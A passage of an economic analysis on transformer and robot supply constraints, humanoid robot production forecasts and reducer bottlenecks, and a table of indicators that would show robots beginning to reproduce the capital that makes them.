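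Buyers also wait years for large transformers. A data centre cannot run its chips without a grid connection and enough electricians to wire it. These shortages differ from the limits in input-output tables. The economy could make more transformers and train more electricians, but firms and workers would first have to believe that the demand will last. Toolmakers had the same doubt in 1940, and the government removed it by placing the orders itself.

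### Robots

About 5 million industrial robots are now in use in factories, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The stock grew by 9% in 2025, a rate that would double it in eight years, and it has more than doubled over the past seven. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which would keep the stock growing at roughly the present rate.

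Most of these robots are arms fixed in place that repeat a programmed movement. Humanoids are far fewer, but their numbers are growing faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* reports that IFR counted only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use that year. Many of the 7,000 went to buyers who wanted data for training AI models, and carmakers testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten. Denain and Rivière think the six-month doubling time is probably anomalous, because few buyers yet want the robots for productive work.

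Output is expected to be much higher in 2026. Bank of America forecasts deliveries of 90,000 humanoids that year and 1.2 million by 2030. New assembly lines make the 2026 forecast more plausible. According to Evidence Engineering's newsletter article *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, a line in the Chinese city of Foshan has assembled one humanoid every 30 minutes since late March, with a target of 10,000 a year. At that pace, the line would have to run 5,000 hours a year, or nearly 14 hours every day, to meet its target.

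Parts could limit humanoid robot output sooner than assembly. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière assume six planetary and four cycloidal reducers per robot. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought these reducers. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. Most other parts, such as cameras and batteries, are plentiful.

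The two researchers suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would need unusual luck. China can build a factory in six to nine months at best, while most Western countries need two years or more. A Western carmaker could convert an existing plant in six to ten months.

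Assembling humanoid robots seems to need only modest labour and space. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor, less than American aircraft makers added during the war. It would also take about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. That is roughly 80 to 250 robots a year per factory worker. Most of the human work in a robot is therefore in its parts and materials, so automating final assembly would remove only a small part of it.

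Denain and Rivière estimate how fast ordinary human engineers, managers and workers could build a robot industry on their own. They deliberately leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production, so their estimates don't measure how fast the industry could copy itself.

### Signs that equipment was reproducing itself

All this equipment was expanded by employing people. Toolmakers hired five times as many workers, and data-centre builders compete for construction crews and buy from factories staffed by human technicians. The four companies' spending in 2026 equals a little over 2% of American GDP. If investors put that share of GDP each year into factories that could reproduce themselves at a rate of 0.6 a year, the economy would double in about seven years, according to Binder's equation. But data centres produce calculations, and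 turning those into transformers or memory plants still requires people.

Several measurements would show a change. The table compares their state in late 2026 with what self-reproducing capital would produce.

| What to measure | Late 2026 | What would point to self-reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in machinery, metals and construction | Firms short of construction workers | Output grows much faster while employment falls |
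| Where new robots go | Mostly to car, electronics and other factories | A rising share goes to plants that make robots, machine tools and their parts |
| Growth of the whole robot stock | 9% a year | Well above 30% a year, with tens of millions already at work |
| Prices of scarce equipment | Computer prices rising at 13% a year | Prices fall while output doubles |
| Source of funds | Older businesses and, increasingly, borrowing | The new equipment's own output pays for its expansion |

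Each of these could mislead if taken alone. Employment in American metalworking could fall because the country imports more parts. Robot makers could buy their own products for publicity. Prices could fall because demand has collapsed. Evidence from several rows at once, in a country that makes most of its own equipment, would be much harder to explain in these ways.

A few companies have begun to connect parts of the loop in which robots help make more robots. The German company Schaeffler makes robot joints for the London start-up Humanoid and plans to put a four-digit number of Humanoid's robots into its own plants by 2032, according to TNW's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*. China still refines the magnets in those joints, and that many robots would be a small addition for a large manufacturer. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that the Chinese company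 UBTech has opened a factory where humanoids assemble other humanoids. FANUC's arms have assembled arms since 2001 without their numbers growing explosively, so a factory of this kind is weak evidence of explosive growth unless its suppliers change too.

The most direct measure would be the hours of human work in a dollar's worth of new machinery, including the work of supplying parts, metal and power. Economists can calculate this from input-output tables, but these are published too late to catch a rapid change. Such a change would show up first in monthly employment and production figures for equipment-making industries.
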